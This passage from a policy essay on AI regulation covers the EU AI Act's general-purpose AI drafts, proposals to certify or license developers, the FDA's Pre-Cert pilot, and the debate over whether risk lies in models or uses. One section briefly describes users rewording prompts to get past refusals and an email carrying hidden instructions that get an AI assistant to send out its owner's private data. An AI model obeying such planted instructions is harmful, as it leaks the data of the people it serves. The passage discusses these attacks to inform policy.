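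This was a serious system of control, and some of it resembled what the French draft would have required. But it was voluntary, and OpenAI could change it at any time. It also worked only because OpenAI kept the model on its own computers. A company that released its model for download could ban the same uses but would have no way to enforce the bans.

OpenAI's best argument was about the wording of Article 4c. Under the French draft, a company that studied how people might misuse its system could collect evidence that gave it "sufficient reasons" to expect misuse, and so lose the exemption, while a competitor that had never looked could claim to have no such reasons. OpenAI warned that the clause might encourage providers "to turn a blind eye to potential risks". A regulator could have replied that wilful ignorance is not good faith. Even so, it is a bad idea to write a safety law that might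 lead a company's lawyers to advise against safety research.

The company proposed a replacement under which a provider would keep the exemption if it excluded high-risk uses, periodically assessed how people might misuse the system, and took reasonable steps against the risks it found. This would have fixed the incentive, but it would also have made the exemption much easier to keep, because a company that took reasonable steps would have had no further duties under Article 4b, such as checking its training data or documenting its model for the vendors that built on it.

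Daniel Leufer, an analyst at the digital rights group Access Now, reviewed the paper for Time and summarised it as "trust us to self-regulate". That was a little unfair, since OpenAI had offered to make two of its practices legal conditions of the exemption. Leufer had a better point when he told Perrigo that OpenAI boasted about its safety measures but refused when anyone proposed making them a regulatory minimum.

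OpenAI also opposed an amendment proposed in April 2022 by the two committees leading the European Parliament's work on the act. The amendment would have classified a system as high-risk if it generated text that a reader could mistake for authentic human writing. OpenAI objected that GPT-3 and its image generator, DALL·E, would then be high-risk merely because they could theoretically produce such content. It preferred to rely on the act's existing duty to tell people when content is artificial.

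The amendment came closer to model-level regulation than anything in the Council's drafts, because it applied to systems based on what they could produce, regardless of the customer's purpose. It was also poorly targeted, since it would have covered a program that writes polite emails but not a model that gave excellent advice on making a weapon if the text was obviously machine-written. Parliament left the amendment out of the version of the act that it approved in June 2023. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of the campaign network European Digital Rights told Time.

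### Who was best placed to act

Both sides said the duties should go to whoever could best carry them out. Matteo Quattrocchi, BSA's policy director, told Tech Monitor that obligations should go to "the entities best placed to mitigate challenges and concerns". The Mozilla Foundation's *How the EU Can Take On General Purpose AI* uses almost the same test, but concludes that both the original developers and the companies that adapt their models for high-risk uses should have duties. According to Perrigo, Microsoft and Google wanted the heaviest duties to fall on companies that deliberately applied AI to a high-risk use.

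Which company should have a duty depends on the task. In the hiring example, each company can see and change only part of the tool, so a law that gives every duty to one of them will require something that company cannot do. The model company is the obvious one to run general tests, such as whether the model rates identical work histories differently when the applicant's age changes.

There was a good case for requiring model companies to document their models, test them for common flaws and inform their customers. The industry answered that companies could arrange this among themselves. *Comment on the Council's General Approach* (2022), from the German digital industry association Bitkom, opposed covering general-purpose AI but agreed that the final provider needed guaranteed cooperation from others in the supply chain. It is hard to see what would guarantee that cooperation if the supplier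 had no legal duty, since a small vendor has little bargaining power.

The case for making model companies assess every possible high-risk use was much weaker. They would have had to guess at thousands of products, and their documents would probably have been too general to help anyone assess a particular hiring tool. Mozilla also criticised a system in which either the provider or the adapter carries all the main obligations. The French draft gave duties to both, but it still required the model company to manage risks across every high-risk use it had not excluded.

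### What the Council agreed in December 2022

The Czech presidency kept Articles 4a to 4c but changed when most of them would take effect. Member states' ambassadors approved its text unanimously on 18 November, and ministers adopted it as the Council's negotiating position on 6 December. The provisions on general-purpose AI had not changed since late September, according to Open Future's *The Council adopts common position on the AI Act*. The ten associations therefore failed to get them removed, and ChatGPT was released too late to affect them.

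The Council of the EU's *General approach* (2022) would have made general-purpose systems that might serve high-risk uses meet the act's requirements for high-risk systems, but only once the Commission had decided how. The Commission would have up to 18 months after the law entered into force to do this through implementing acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under the supervision of national governments. It would first have to consult the public and study the likely effects, and it would have to adapt each requirement to what was technically feasible and to how companies supply AI to one another.

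This went further than the French draft in that it referred to all the high-risk requirements, including logs and human oversight, but nobody could tell whether the eventual duties would be heavier or lighter. The delay was reasonable because officials did not yet know how to apply the data requirements to a model trained on a large part of the internet. But it also moved the central dispute out of the legislature. Bitkom, which opposed the duties in any form, objected to the delay too, because it left such an important question to the EU's administration.

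The Council kept the exclusion for providers that ruled out high-risk uses and the "sufficient reasons" clause to which OpenAI had objected. It somewhat broadened the duty to act on misuse, which no longer depended on a statistically significant trend. Once a provider detected misuse or somebody informed it of misuse, it had to respond in proportion to the scale and seriousness of the misuse.

OpenAI had more success with the list of high-risk uses. The Council added an exception for systems whose output is "purely accessory" to a decision and therefore unlikely to create a significant risk. Software that drafts a job advertisement for a recruiter to edit would probably qualify. Leufer told Perrigo that an exemption added after September was very close to what OpenAI wanted. The timing does not prove that OpenAI caused the change, because many companies had been lobbying for a narrower list.

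For the hiring example, the Council's text would have meant the following:

- A model company that allowed hiring uses had to cooperate with the vendor and give it the information it needed to comply. This duty did not depend on the implementing acts, although the Commission could later specify what information to share. The duties to test, document, assess and monitor the model did depend on them.
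- A model company that banned all high-risk uses in good faith owed only a response to misuse, unless it already had sufficient reason to expect that misuse.
- The vendor owed the full duties of a provider for its tool, because a score that ranks applicants is not purely accessory to the decision about whom to interview.
- The employer owed the duties of a user.

Supporters of supplier duties made considerable progress in about a year. In November 2021 the Slovenian presidency proposed that supplying a general-purpose model should trigger no duties. By December 2022 the national governments had agreed that the supplier of such a model should share responsibility for high-risk products built on it. This was a negotiating position, however, and Parliament had not yet voted on its own. Parliament later took a different approach. According to a subsequent note from the Council of the EU, it set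 requirements for foundation models directly in the law, to apply before anyone builds them into a product. The final act of 2024 contains separate rules for general-purpose models.

The Council's duties also remained tied to the Commission's list of uses. Article 4b would not have applied to a model merely because it could help someone write malicious software, since that was not one of the eight areas. A model company would have assessed its own compliance, as the hiring vendor did, and would not have needed any authority's approval before training or releasing the model.

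## The case for approving or licensing developers, and why it looked radical

No official text of the period required a company to get permission before training or releasing a general AI model. A few writers, most of them American lawyers, wanted an agency to examine at least some AI systems first. Matthew Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, complained of "radio silence" from legal scholars, and Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024), in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, still found that legal scholarship had offered little on regulating AI as a technology rather than application by application. Even the most detailed proposals fell well short of requiring a licence to train a model.

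### A safety certificate and what it does to liability

Scherer, an attorney in private practice, sketched a statute called the Artificial Intelligence Development Act. The legislature would set the goals of keeping AI safe, secure, open to human control and aligned with human interests. A new agency of specialists would certify individual AI systems as safe but could not ban uncertified ones. Scherer thought the power to ban systems would stifle innovation, so he used liability law to give companies a reason to seek certification.

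An applicant would first test its system in a closed environment under the agency's rules. It would then submit the complete source code, a description of the hardware and software used in testing, and the test results. The agency would run its own tests and judge the system against published standards. Scherer suggested that these standards cover the risk of physical harm, "goal alignment" and mechanisms for keeping people in control. The agency could also certify a system only for particular settings.

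Suppose a delivery robot hits a pedestrian and causes $2 million in injuries. One company wrote the robot's software, a second built the robot, a third sold it and a fourth operates it. How much she can recover depends on the certificate.

- If the agency had certified the system and nobody had altered it, she has to prove that someone was negligent in designing, making or operating it. If the fault was one that no careful company would have found, she gets nothing. If she wins but all the companies are insolvent, she can claim the unpaid amount from a fund that the agency runs.
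- If the system had no certificate, liability is strict, so she only has to prove that the AI caused her injury. She can collect the whole $2 million from any one of the four companies, which must then sue the others for their shares.
- If the agency had certified the system but the seller later changed the software, a court holds a hearing to find the point at which the product departed from the certified version. The software company and the builder keep their limited liability, while the seller and the operator face strict liability.

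Suppose the companies expect five accidents like this over the product's life, and victims could prove negligence in one of them. The expected bill is $10 million without a certificate and $2 million with one, so certification is worth having if it costs less than $8 million. The companies have a reason to make the robot safer in either case.

The incentive is much weaker for very large harms. A company with $100 million in assets loses the same $100 million whether its uncertified system does $200 million of damage or $200 billion. Compulsory insurance, which Scherer mentioned as an alternative, would raise the limit on what a company could pay but not remove it. He also accepted that if AI posed a catastrophic risk, something as rigorous as the approval of medicines might be necessary. A model bill for US states from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would make developers of the most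 advanced models pay for catastrophic harms without proof of negligence or defect, but the incentive would still be limited by what a developer can pay.

Scherer's plan let anyone train a model without getting a license or telling the agency. Strict liability applied to uncertified systems that companies sold or used commercially. His rules for testing came a little closer to licensing training. He suggested that, to keep tests closed off from the world, the agency might exclude networked computers, robots that could manipulate objects, and systems "above a certain threshold of computational power". He gave no figure for the threshold. Ignoring the rules would not have been illegal, but the developer would have lost its exemption from strict liability during testing.

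### Approval before sale

In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), Andrew Tutt, a US Justice Department lawyer writing in a personal capacity, proposed a stricter approach modeled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines in the United States. A company would need a federal agency's approval before distributing or selling certain complex and dangerous algorithms. The company would have to show that each algorithm was safe and effective for its intended use and that adequate measures were in place against harmful misuse.

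Tutt chose medicines because doctors often use drugs whose workings nobody fully understands. Trials can show that a drug helps patients before anyone can explain why, and he expected regulators to need the same kind of evidence about programs that learn from data. He described how Watson, IBM's quiz-playing system, answered "Toronto" to a question in the category "U.S. Cities". Its engineers could offer several explanations but did not know which was right and had no ready way to prevent the same mistake.

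Most software would not have needed review. Tutt sketched a scale of five types of algorithm. Type 0 follows a fixed set of instructions, Type 1 behaves in ways that are easy to predict and explain, and Type 2 is a "black box" whose behaviour is difficult or impossible to predict or explain. Type 3 could pass a Turing test by conversing like a human, and Type 4 could repeatedly improve itself. The agency would have concentrated on the most opaque, complex and dangerous types.

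Tutt's proposed agency could also set performance standards for particular uses. One example would have required the hiring tool's vendor to show, with 95% confidence, that the tool did not under-represent any protected group among the favoured applicants by more than 20%. Under New York's later audit law, an employer could publish a much worse result and keep using the tool.

Tutt's example of self-driving cars shows how hard it can be to prove safety before sale. An applicant would need to show, again with 95% confidence, that its car has fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. Even with no fatal accidents, a test fleet would have to drive about 265 million miles, more than 150 times as far as X's self-driving cars had driven by mid-2016. Tutt expected the agency and the applicant to work out suitable studies together, and simulations or records of lesser crashes might have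 helped. But the agency would still have had to accept weaker evidence than his standard implies, or allow the cars on the road in stages.

Tutt anticipated earlier than most of his contemporaries that a single algorithm might one day drive a car and fly an aeroplane, and that Watson might advise both doctors and bankers. Two sector regulators could then reach different conclusions about the same algorithm, and neither would learn much from the other's work. He therefore wanted one agency to have final authority over the safety of algorithms in any product.

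This was closer to a licence than Scherer's plan because a company that sold an unapproved algorithm would have broken the law. It still did not regulate training. The approval also covered an intended use, so a model like GPT-3, which had no particular use to approve, would have posed the same problem as it did for the EU's first draft. Tutt defined Types 3 and 4 by ability alone, however, so an agency that applied those categories could have regulated a model before anyone had decided what to do with it.

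### Measurement first

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark started from the fact that governments knew too little to write good AI rules of any kind. Whittlestone worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Clark was a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. They wanted governments to measure AI continuously, as they measure inflation or road traffic, and to employ people who understood the results.

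Part of the work would concern products already in use. NIST had shown in 2019 that this was possible by testing more than a hundred face recognition systems and publishing some 1,200 pages of technical analysis alongside its findings. Whittlestone and Clark wanted such tests to be run regularly, so that officials would notice when a company's update made its product worse. Officials would also monitor research by following scores on standard tests, counting papers on subjects such as automated hacking, and estimating from publications how much computing power each result had taken. Because the compute used to train a language model was related to its potential for benefit and harm, Whittlestone and Clark suggested that tracking where companies used large amounts could give early notice of who was about to build a very capable system.

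They proposed no permits, and they explained in a footnote that officials would examine what was commercially available and seek no more information than an ordinary customer could get. This limit would have made the plan easy for companies to accept, but it suits an early warning system poorly. A customer sees a model only after its release, and a developer can stop publishing its compute figures, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 in March 2023.

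More recent proposals go much further. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls for laws that make developers report their models' capabilities, safety incidents and hardware stocks to governments, with protection for employees who report problems. It warns that a company could otherwise train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. Clark also moved beyond measurement alone. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Hadfield and Clark proposed that governments require AI companies to buy oversight from private regulators.

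Whittlestone and Clark's proposal was the furthest of the three from a licence, but an agency could hardly have issued sensible licences without the measurement capacity it described. They predicted that governments without this capacity would be caught by surprise and would legislate in a hurry. They also worried that a measurement office might produce figures no policymaker needed, so they advised starting with small projects for a particular department. A legislature could have adopted most of this in 2021 without settling any of the arguments about licensing.

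### The FDA tries approving companies

Scherer and Tutt both wanted an agency to judge a product. A developer's licence would also depend on judging the company, and between 2017 and 2022 the FDA tried doing that for medical software. Manufacturers update such software often, and the agency thought its usual reviews were too slow and rigid for it. The idea was that a company with a good record of building and monitoring software might need less scrutiny of each product. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* outlines the steps:

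1. The FDA appraises the company's "culture of quality and organizational excellence", including how it tests software, handles complaints and protects patients.
2. It decides whether a particular product needs a review before sale.
3. If so, it carries out a shortened review.
4. It follows the product's performance in real use.

Nine companies took part, including Apple, Samsung and Tidepool, a non-profit that makes software for people with diabetes. The agency explained in its final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), that it stopped at nine because the Paperwork Reduction Act would have required it to get approval from the White House budget office to collect identical information from ten or more.

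The FDA first checked old applications to see whether an appraisal of the company could have replaced some of the paperwork. Reviewers could work with a plain statement that a company had passed, or with a full account of the appraisal. A summary of middling length worked worst because it left them with more questions than answers. The agency then began comparing mock applications with real ones, while the real products still went through the normal process. It also collected 250 measures of a software company's performance, in nine groups including defects, security and complaints.

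Existing law limited what the FDA could do in the pilot. The agency was working under Congress's 1976 framework for medical devices, and it could not require the nine companies to provide anything the law did not already demand. It also had to confine the trial to the procedure for new kinds of device, which left few products to study. When the FDA clears a device through that procedure, it sets conditions for every later device that is substantially equivalent, whoever makes it. Special conditions for one volunteer would therefore have bound competitors that had never joined the pilot. In September 2022 the agency concluded that it could not implement the programme without new legislation. According to RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*, at least one expert who had warned about this early on felt vindicated.

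New powers would not have solved everything, because the FDA found that appraising a company could not replace checking clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk products. The agency could not yet say even which low-risk products could safely skip review. This was partly because the pilot's first appraisals had no fixed criteria and produced results too vague to base a decision on.

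The FDA's pilot was a small trial in one industry, and it offered trusted companies lighter treatment, whereas a licence would keep untrusted companies out. It is still useful evidence about licensing AI developers. The FDA had reviewed products before sale for decades, yet it needed Congress to act before it could rely on approving companies. No agency was likely to have the power to license AI developers under existing statutes. The pilot also suggests that a licence based on a company's general competence would have to be paired with tests of each important model.

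### Objections that depended on the time

Under a licensing law, people have to be able to know in advance whether they need a licence. Thierer and Castillo, who criticised both Scherer's act and Tutt's agency in their 2016 submission to the White House, thought this impossible while the boundaries of AI were "amorphous and ever changing". Scherer accepted that experts had no agreed definition. He wanted the agency to write one, have the legislature ratify it, and revise it periodically. He admitted that the definition would probably cover too much or too little, but that is a familiar problem in law.

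This answer works reasonably well for a liability scheme, where a badly drawn line costs somebody money, but less well for a licence, where the same mistake could make a programmer's ordinary work illegal. Tutt's scale did not solve the problem, because "difficult to predict or explain" describes plenty of harmless software, and he left the agency to judge which programs were dangerous. In 2016 nobody could name a quantity that an official could measure before a model was finished. By 2021 training compute was a candidate, because research had shown how predictably language models improve with it. Compute may be a poor guide to danger, but it made the objection that there was nothing to measure much weaker.

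Opponents also pointed out that AI had caused no catastrophe, and Thierer and Castillo objected to laws against "hypothetical" problems. Tutt replied with the history of the FDA. Until 1938, American companies could sell almost any non-narcotic drug without testing it. In 1937 a Tennessee manufacturer dissolved a bitter antibacterial medicine in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting liquid used as antifreeze, to make it easier for children to swallow. The company sold the mixture without testing it on people or animals. More than a hundred people died, most of them children, and the following year Congress passed a law that authorised review before sale. Tutt warned that "too soon" could turn into "too late" almost overnight, and he thought regulators of algorithms should not wait for a similar disaster.

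The episode supports his argument about the harm of waiting, but it also supports his opponents. The FDA already knew that diethylene glycol was a deadly poison, and a simple animal test would have exposed the danger. An AI agency in 2017 would have had no comparable test for a catastrophic system, so it would have approved or refused products based on little more than opinion.

Scherer's better argument for acting early was that liability and recalls work after an injury, so they are of little use against a harm too large to compensate or reverse. The absence of a catastrophe therefore cannot by itself settle whether developers should need licences. In 2016 that absence was a fair reason to put research and testing ahead of licences, but it would stop being one once good tests found dangerous abilities, even if nobody had yet been hurt.

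The way people did AI research also made licensing look impractical, an objection Scherer set out more fully than his critics did. A nuclear plant or a chemical works needs a large site and many staff, so an inspector can find it. But a programmer can contribute to an AI project from a bedroom, unknown to the other contributors and perhaps in another country. By April 2015 users had made more than 18,000 changes to scikit-learn, a free library of machine learning software, and on one day that month nine people made nineteen of them. The contributors could not know who would later build the library into a product. Scherer added that if one country imposed strict rules, a company could cheaply move its work to another.

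He answered that large companies were coming to dominate the field. Google had paid $500 million for the British laboratory DeepMind in 2014 and made more than a dozen purchases in AI and robotics over two years. Courts were also used to dividing responsibility among the many suppliers of a product such as a car. Against the same objection, Whittlestone and Clark added that open publication makes a field easier for governments to watch.

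In 2016 it would have been absurd to license everyone who might contribute to an AI system. This objection weakened as the most capable models came to require expensive clusters of specialised chips, because the few organisations that could pay for them were much easier to find than individual students working on laptops. The objection also never applied equally to every kind of licence. For example, a rule about commercial sale would not have affected the volunteers who maintained scikit-learn.

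### Objections that would apply at any time

Some objections applied regardless of how models worked or how much anyone knew about them, including one from American constitutional law. Thierer and Castillo called approval schemes "prior restraints" on innovation, borrowing a legal term for rules that make people get official permission before they speak or publish. Their argument was economic, but opponents of licensing could also make a legal one. In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a weapon and told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, that he needed a licence to publish the source code of an encryption program. In 1999 a panel of federal appeals judges ruled that this licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court later withdrew the decision so that it could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules in the meantime.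 In 2000 another appeals court held that source code is protected speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

Courts can still restrict code that is protected as speech. In 2001 a third appeals court upheld an order against a website that had posted a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs. The judges agreed that the code was speech, but they allowed the restriction because it targeted what the program did. A government defending an AI licence would probably make a similar argument. It could add that people learn ideas by reading source code, whereas hardly anyone can learn much by reading the billions of numbers in a trained model.

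The force of the objection depends on what the licence forbids. Scherer's scheme mostly concerned commercial products and banned nothing. Tutt's was much more vulnerable because it would have covered even algorithms distributed free of charge. A permit to train a large model would restrict an industrial activity, at least until the government tried to use it to control publication. The objection is a good reason for American legislators to draft carefully, but it has little bearing on countries with different constitutions.

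Licences can also protect the companies that already hold them. An $8 million approval process would barely affect a company with $10 billion in revenue, but it may deter a start-up with $10 million in the bank. Large companies can spend years cultivating the officials who write the tests. Tutt admitted that an agency with broad, concentrated power risked regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. He thought the likely alternative was worse, because scattered authority would lead to incoherence and inaction. He also doubted that dividing the work would prevent capture, since consumer groups find it harder to oppose a rich industry in many state legislatures than before one federal agency.

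The FDA's pilot partly supports the critics, because it rewarded companies that could demonstrate a good record, which a new company doesn't have. The AI Now Institute's later assessment, *Why an independent agency and why the FDA*, raises a related worry that approval could become "check-box certification" and draw attention away from enforcing existing law.

Licence designers can reduce the harm to competition by exempting small developers or charging fees in proportion to revenue, but each exemption lets some risky models through. Leaving the industry alone has a similar drawback. Whittlestone and Clark warned that companies would end up assessing their own systems if governments took no part in setting standards for assessment. The competition objection is therefore strongest against costly licences for ordinary products, which pose too little danger to justify shutting out competitors.

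A third objection concerns foreign rivals. In the early 1990s the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote, in a passage Scherer quotes, that the advantages of automation are so great that a country forbidding human-level AI "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Many people who worried about AI in 2022 made the same argument. They feared that restraint would mostly slow the United States, or the more careful American companies, and leave reckless developers ahead.

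Rules about sale are easier to apply to foreign developers than rules about training. A foreign company that wants American customers has to meet the same standard as an American one, and under Scherer's scheme an injured customer could collect from the local seller. A training licence binds only developers within reach of the government that issues it, so a foreign laboratory could train a model that an American one could not, and then publish it for anyone to download.

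In *Let’s think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace gave the best reply. She argued that if a technology would do its own makers more harm than good, they have no reason to race for it and only need to understand this. She also noted that countries have largely refrained from editing the genes of human embryos without any explicit agreement, although it might make them more competitive. When somebody in China did it anyway, the authorities imprisoned him. Her reply works best for the most extreme dangers. If a model is very profitable for its developer and most of the harm falls on other people, the incentive to race is real, and a government acting alone would give something up.

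The last objection is that licensing could draw legislators' limited time away from existing harms. The researcher Kate Crawford argued in the *New York Times* in June 2016 that talk of AI as a threat to human existence distracted from the damage it was already doing to people at work and in the courts. A licensing agency built around future disasters might do little for a rejected job applicant or a defendant with a wrong risk score. Companies might also prefer to discuss a distant danger rather than a discrimination claim.

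None of the three proposals deserved that criticism. Tutt included discrimination in hiring among his performance standards. Whittlestone and Clark gave biased face recognition more space than any extreme risk. Scherer wrote that someone could see a problem of control without believing in existential risk. His example was the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading programs disrupted the stock market faster than people could intervene. Testing a model for bias takes similar skills to testing it for other faults. The criticism does apply to an agency told to look only for catastrophes. Giving that agency a wider task, or leaving existing regulators enough money for theirs, could answer it.

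### The view from inside AI safety

The people most afraid of advanced AI had generally not campaigned for licences, although Elon Musk had suggested some government oversight in 2014. On 22 December 2022, three weeks after the release of ChatGPT, Grace, who ran the research group AI Impacts, said that most of the people she knew who worried about extinction had dismissed without much thought the idea of actively slowing AI down. They were willing to spend a decade trying to design a perfectly safe superhuman machine, but they thought persuading people not to build a dangerous one was hopelessly ambitious.

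Grace had collected the reasons people working on AI safety gave for not trying to slow AI down. Some expected to lose an arms race or thought worldwide coordination was out of reach. Others assumed that regulators understood too little about advanced AI to control it, which was partly true of everyone because advanced AI did not exist yet. People working on safety also had friends in the companies building AI and thought those friendships helped keep safety on the agenda, so campaigning for slower progress felt like a betrayal. Some were uncomfortable about appearing to oppose technology. The phrase "slowing down AI" also made people think of sabotage or terrorism, although Grace meant more ordinary measures, such as shared rules among laboratories about when to pause a release.

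Grace detected something close to a taboo in this community. Hers is one person's account of a large group, and she said that things might look different in Washington, but it helps explain why so few detailed proposals existed. Industry groups were very unlikely to write them, most civil-rights campaigners focused on particular uses, and many of the people who feared the models themselves thought the politics hopeless.

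She thought they were wrong to see restraint as radical, and listed valuable technologies that caution had slowed, including nuclear power, human cloning and genetically modified food. In the 1970s, researchers working with recombinant DNA agreed to a moratorium and then to ongoing guidelines. Governments evidently hold back technologies that people would pay for, so a licence for AI developers would have had many precedents outside computing.

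Grace also cited vaccines against strep A, a bacterial infection that by her figures kills 500,000 people a year. The FDA banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. Grace used the ban to show that societies often accept even excessive caution, but Thierer and Castillo could have used it to show the harm an approval agency can do.

The taboo lasted less than five months after the essay. On 16 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate committee for a new agency to license AI work "above a certain scale of capabilities", according to Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation*.

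## Does the danger lie in the model or in its use?

Altman's request assumed that some models are dangerous enough to control before anyone has decided what to use them for. Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) gave detailed reasons for that assumption. The 24 people who wrote it included Jess Whittlestone and employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, companies that might have needed the licences themselves. In March 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for the other side. They thought policymakers were looking for the danger in the wrong place.

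### An ordinary email with a harmful attachment

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how it will be used. Their main example was phishing, in which a fraudster sends emails to trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. In their own small tests, they found that language models could write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person. But the text of such an email may be completely ordinary, such as a note telling an employee that a deadline is close and asking her to open a file. The harmful part is the file, which the model never receives, so a model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse to write any emails.

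A little arithmetic makes the claim more precise. Suppose that a share *p* of the people who make a certain request intend harm. Let *H* be the harm that a refusal prevents when the person is malicious, and *B* the benefit it destroys when the person is honest. If both kinds of people type the same words, the model has to treat them alike, and refusing does more good than harm only if

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*

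Suppose one in 1,000 requests for an urgent work email comes from a fraudster, refusing a fraudster prevents $50 of harm on average, and an honest email is worth $1 to its writer. Refusing all such requests then prevents 5 cents of harm per request and loses about $1 of benefit. A more intelligent model would do no better, because the request doesn't show whether its sender is a fraudster.

The same trade-off applies to the exceptions. Narayanan and Kapoor thought developers should make models refuse to produce sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They first put nonconsensual sexual images of adults in the same category, then withdrew the example when a reader pointed out that a model cannot tell who has consented. They still thought developers could reasonably make models refuse all intimate images, because users would lose much less than if models refused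 to write any emails.

Biological weapons are a harder case. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the relevant information was already on the internet, that the difficult steps were in the laboratory, and that most of a terrorist's questions would be about ordinary biology. Someone can accept all this and still want the model to refuse some of those questions. If one question in ten million comes from a person planning mass murder, and refusing him prevents $1 billion of harm on average, the refusal is worth $100 per question, but it is worth nothing if a search engine would have told him the same thing. So the disagreement is mostly about *H*, the harm the model adds beyond what people could do without it, which Narayanan and Kapoor call marginal risk. They were judging the models of early 2024, and *H* has to be estimated again for more capable models.

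*How should AI be regulated?* quotes Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, who compares a model to an electric motor. A motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and Ng would regulate those products but not the motor. Jeremy Howard, another AI researcher, quoted in Willison (2024), similarly compares models to web browsers and word processors. He adds that if the makers of general tools were liable for every misuse, only big companies with large legal teams could make them.

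Ng's comparison of a model to a motor works well when somebody has to add a lot to the model before it can do harm. The maker of a motor contributes one part of a guided bomb, and someone else has to supply the explosive and the guidance. The comparison works less well for an AI agent that can choose a target, write the malicious software and carry out the attack, because the agent supplies nearly everything the attack needs.

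### Three reasons to regulate the model

Anderljung and colleagues accepted that the harmfulness of a model's action may depend almost entirely on circumstances that nobody can see during development. They gave the example of copywriting, which can serve a company or a propagandist. They still wanted rules for what they called frontier models, which are highly capable foundation models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon.

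They called their first reason the unexpected capabilities problem. A model's overall error rate falls smoothly as developers add compute and data, but some abilities have appeared quite suddenly, including modular arithmetic and answering questions in Farsi. Researchers disagree about how real these jumps are. Abilities can also emerge after release, as when users found that models solve more problems if told to reason step by step, or when somebody connects a model to a search engine. A legislature can't write a rule for a use nobody has thought of, and the first people to exploit a new ability may be criminals, whom no sector regulator supervises.

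The deployment safety problem is that developers cannot reliably prevent misuse once people have access to a model. Users find wordings that get around its refusals. A third party can also hide instructions in text the model reads, such as an email that gets an AI assistant to send out its owner's private data.

The proliferation problem is that models spread. In 2023, the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create but far less to run, so many more people could misuse one than could build one. In February 2023, Meta gave researchers restricted access to its language model LLaMA, and within a week users had posted its parameters on several websites. The following month, a Stanford team used outputs from an OpenAI model to adapt LLaMA into a rough imitation of ChatGPT for less than $600. Thieves can also steal a model before its developer releases it to anyone.

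These reasons apply to a fairly small group of models. Anderljung and colleagues left out specialised models, even very dangerous ones. Researchers once directed a drug discovery program to look for poisons, and it listed more than 40,000 candidate molecules, including known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues thought more targeted law could deal with such programs, because anyone who builds one intends the harm or at least ought to foresee it. The developer of a general model may not know that it could cause harm.

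But that ignorance also weakens the case for approving models before release. If a model's abilities depend on tools and techniques that people invent later, a test before release will miss some of them. An article in Fortune (2026) made this objection in May, on the grounds that a regulator could not predict what a system would do with a tool that did not exist at certification, and proposed continuous evaluation in real use instead. Anderljung and colleagues had partly anticipated this, since they wanted developers to repeat their risk assessments after release and change their safeguards in response. That works if the developer runs the model on its own computers, but not if thousands of people have already downloaded it.

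### A biased score and a fake video

*Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, advises policymakers to decide which harm they want to prevent before choosing a rule. Whether the danger lies in the model or in its use depends heavily on the harm.

A rule about use is the best place to start with the biased hiring tool. An employment regulator could require the employer or vendor to compare selection rates by age for each job, and could forbid the tool where older applicants did worse without good reason. Such a rule could have prevented much of the harm, whatever kind of model the tool contained. A rule for frontier models would have missed many documented cases of bias, which involved specialised scores and classifiers.

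If the vendor had built its tool on a large language model, requiring the model company to test for age bias would also have helped, though no such test would detect a job description that favoured recent graduates. As NIST has remarked, developers and deployers may see different risks in the same pre-trained model. Narayanan and Kapoor thought their argument was weaker for bias than for misuse.

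The use-based rule's breadth is a drawback that its supporters tend to underrate. The rule applies to every employer that uses the software it covers, including those whose tools are fair. *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* presents the argument that regulating by use sounds friendlier to the market but often covers far more activity than regulating a few models.

Suppose someone generates a realistic video of a mayor taking a bribe. A comedy programme could broadcast it as an obvious joke, or a rival could send it to voters the night before an election and call it leaked footage. A law against deceiving voters could punish the rival and leave the comedians alone. No setting inside the model could do that, because the file is identical in both cases. But the election would be over by the time the police found the sender, so the law would prevent the harm only by deterring people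 who expected to be caught.

A rule for models could require developers to block realistic videos of identifiable people. It would stop the rival if he depended on a company's website, and it would also stop the comedians. If the rival had downloaded a video generator, he could probably remove the block. A compute threshold would be a poor trigger for this rule, since a fairly small model may be able to make a convincing fake.

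Sexual fakes are a different case because they harm the victim even if nobody believes the video, and blocking them hardly inconveniences honest users. Narayanan and Kapoor, who helped develop a way of measuring marginal risk, judged that openly released models added substantially to this harm. Ng has praised the DEFIANCE Act, a US bill that would let victims sue the people who make or share such images. The bill would help victims who know who did it, and a duty on the companies that host image generators would help some of those who don't, so there is a good case for having both.

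Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that relying entirely on defences outside the model burdens the public. Any video might now be artificial, so everyone has to find new ways of checking what they see. They thought developers had a moral duty to share this burden, but knew of no legal tool to make them.

### Hacking with models that anyone can download

In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in cyberattacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models, or bought access to other models from illicit resellers. Breaking into computers was already a crime, but that had not deterred them. Many attackers work from countries where the victim's police can do very little.

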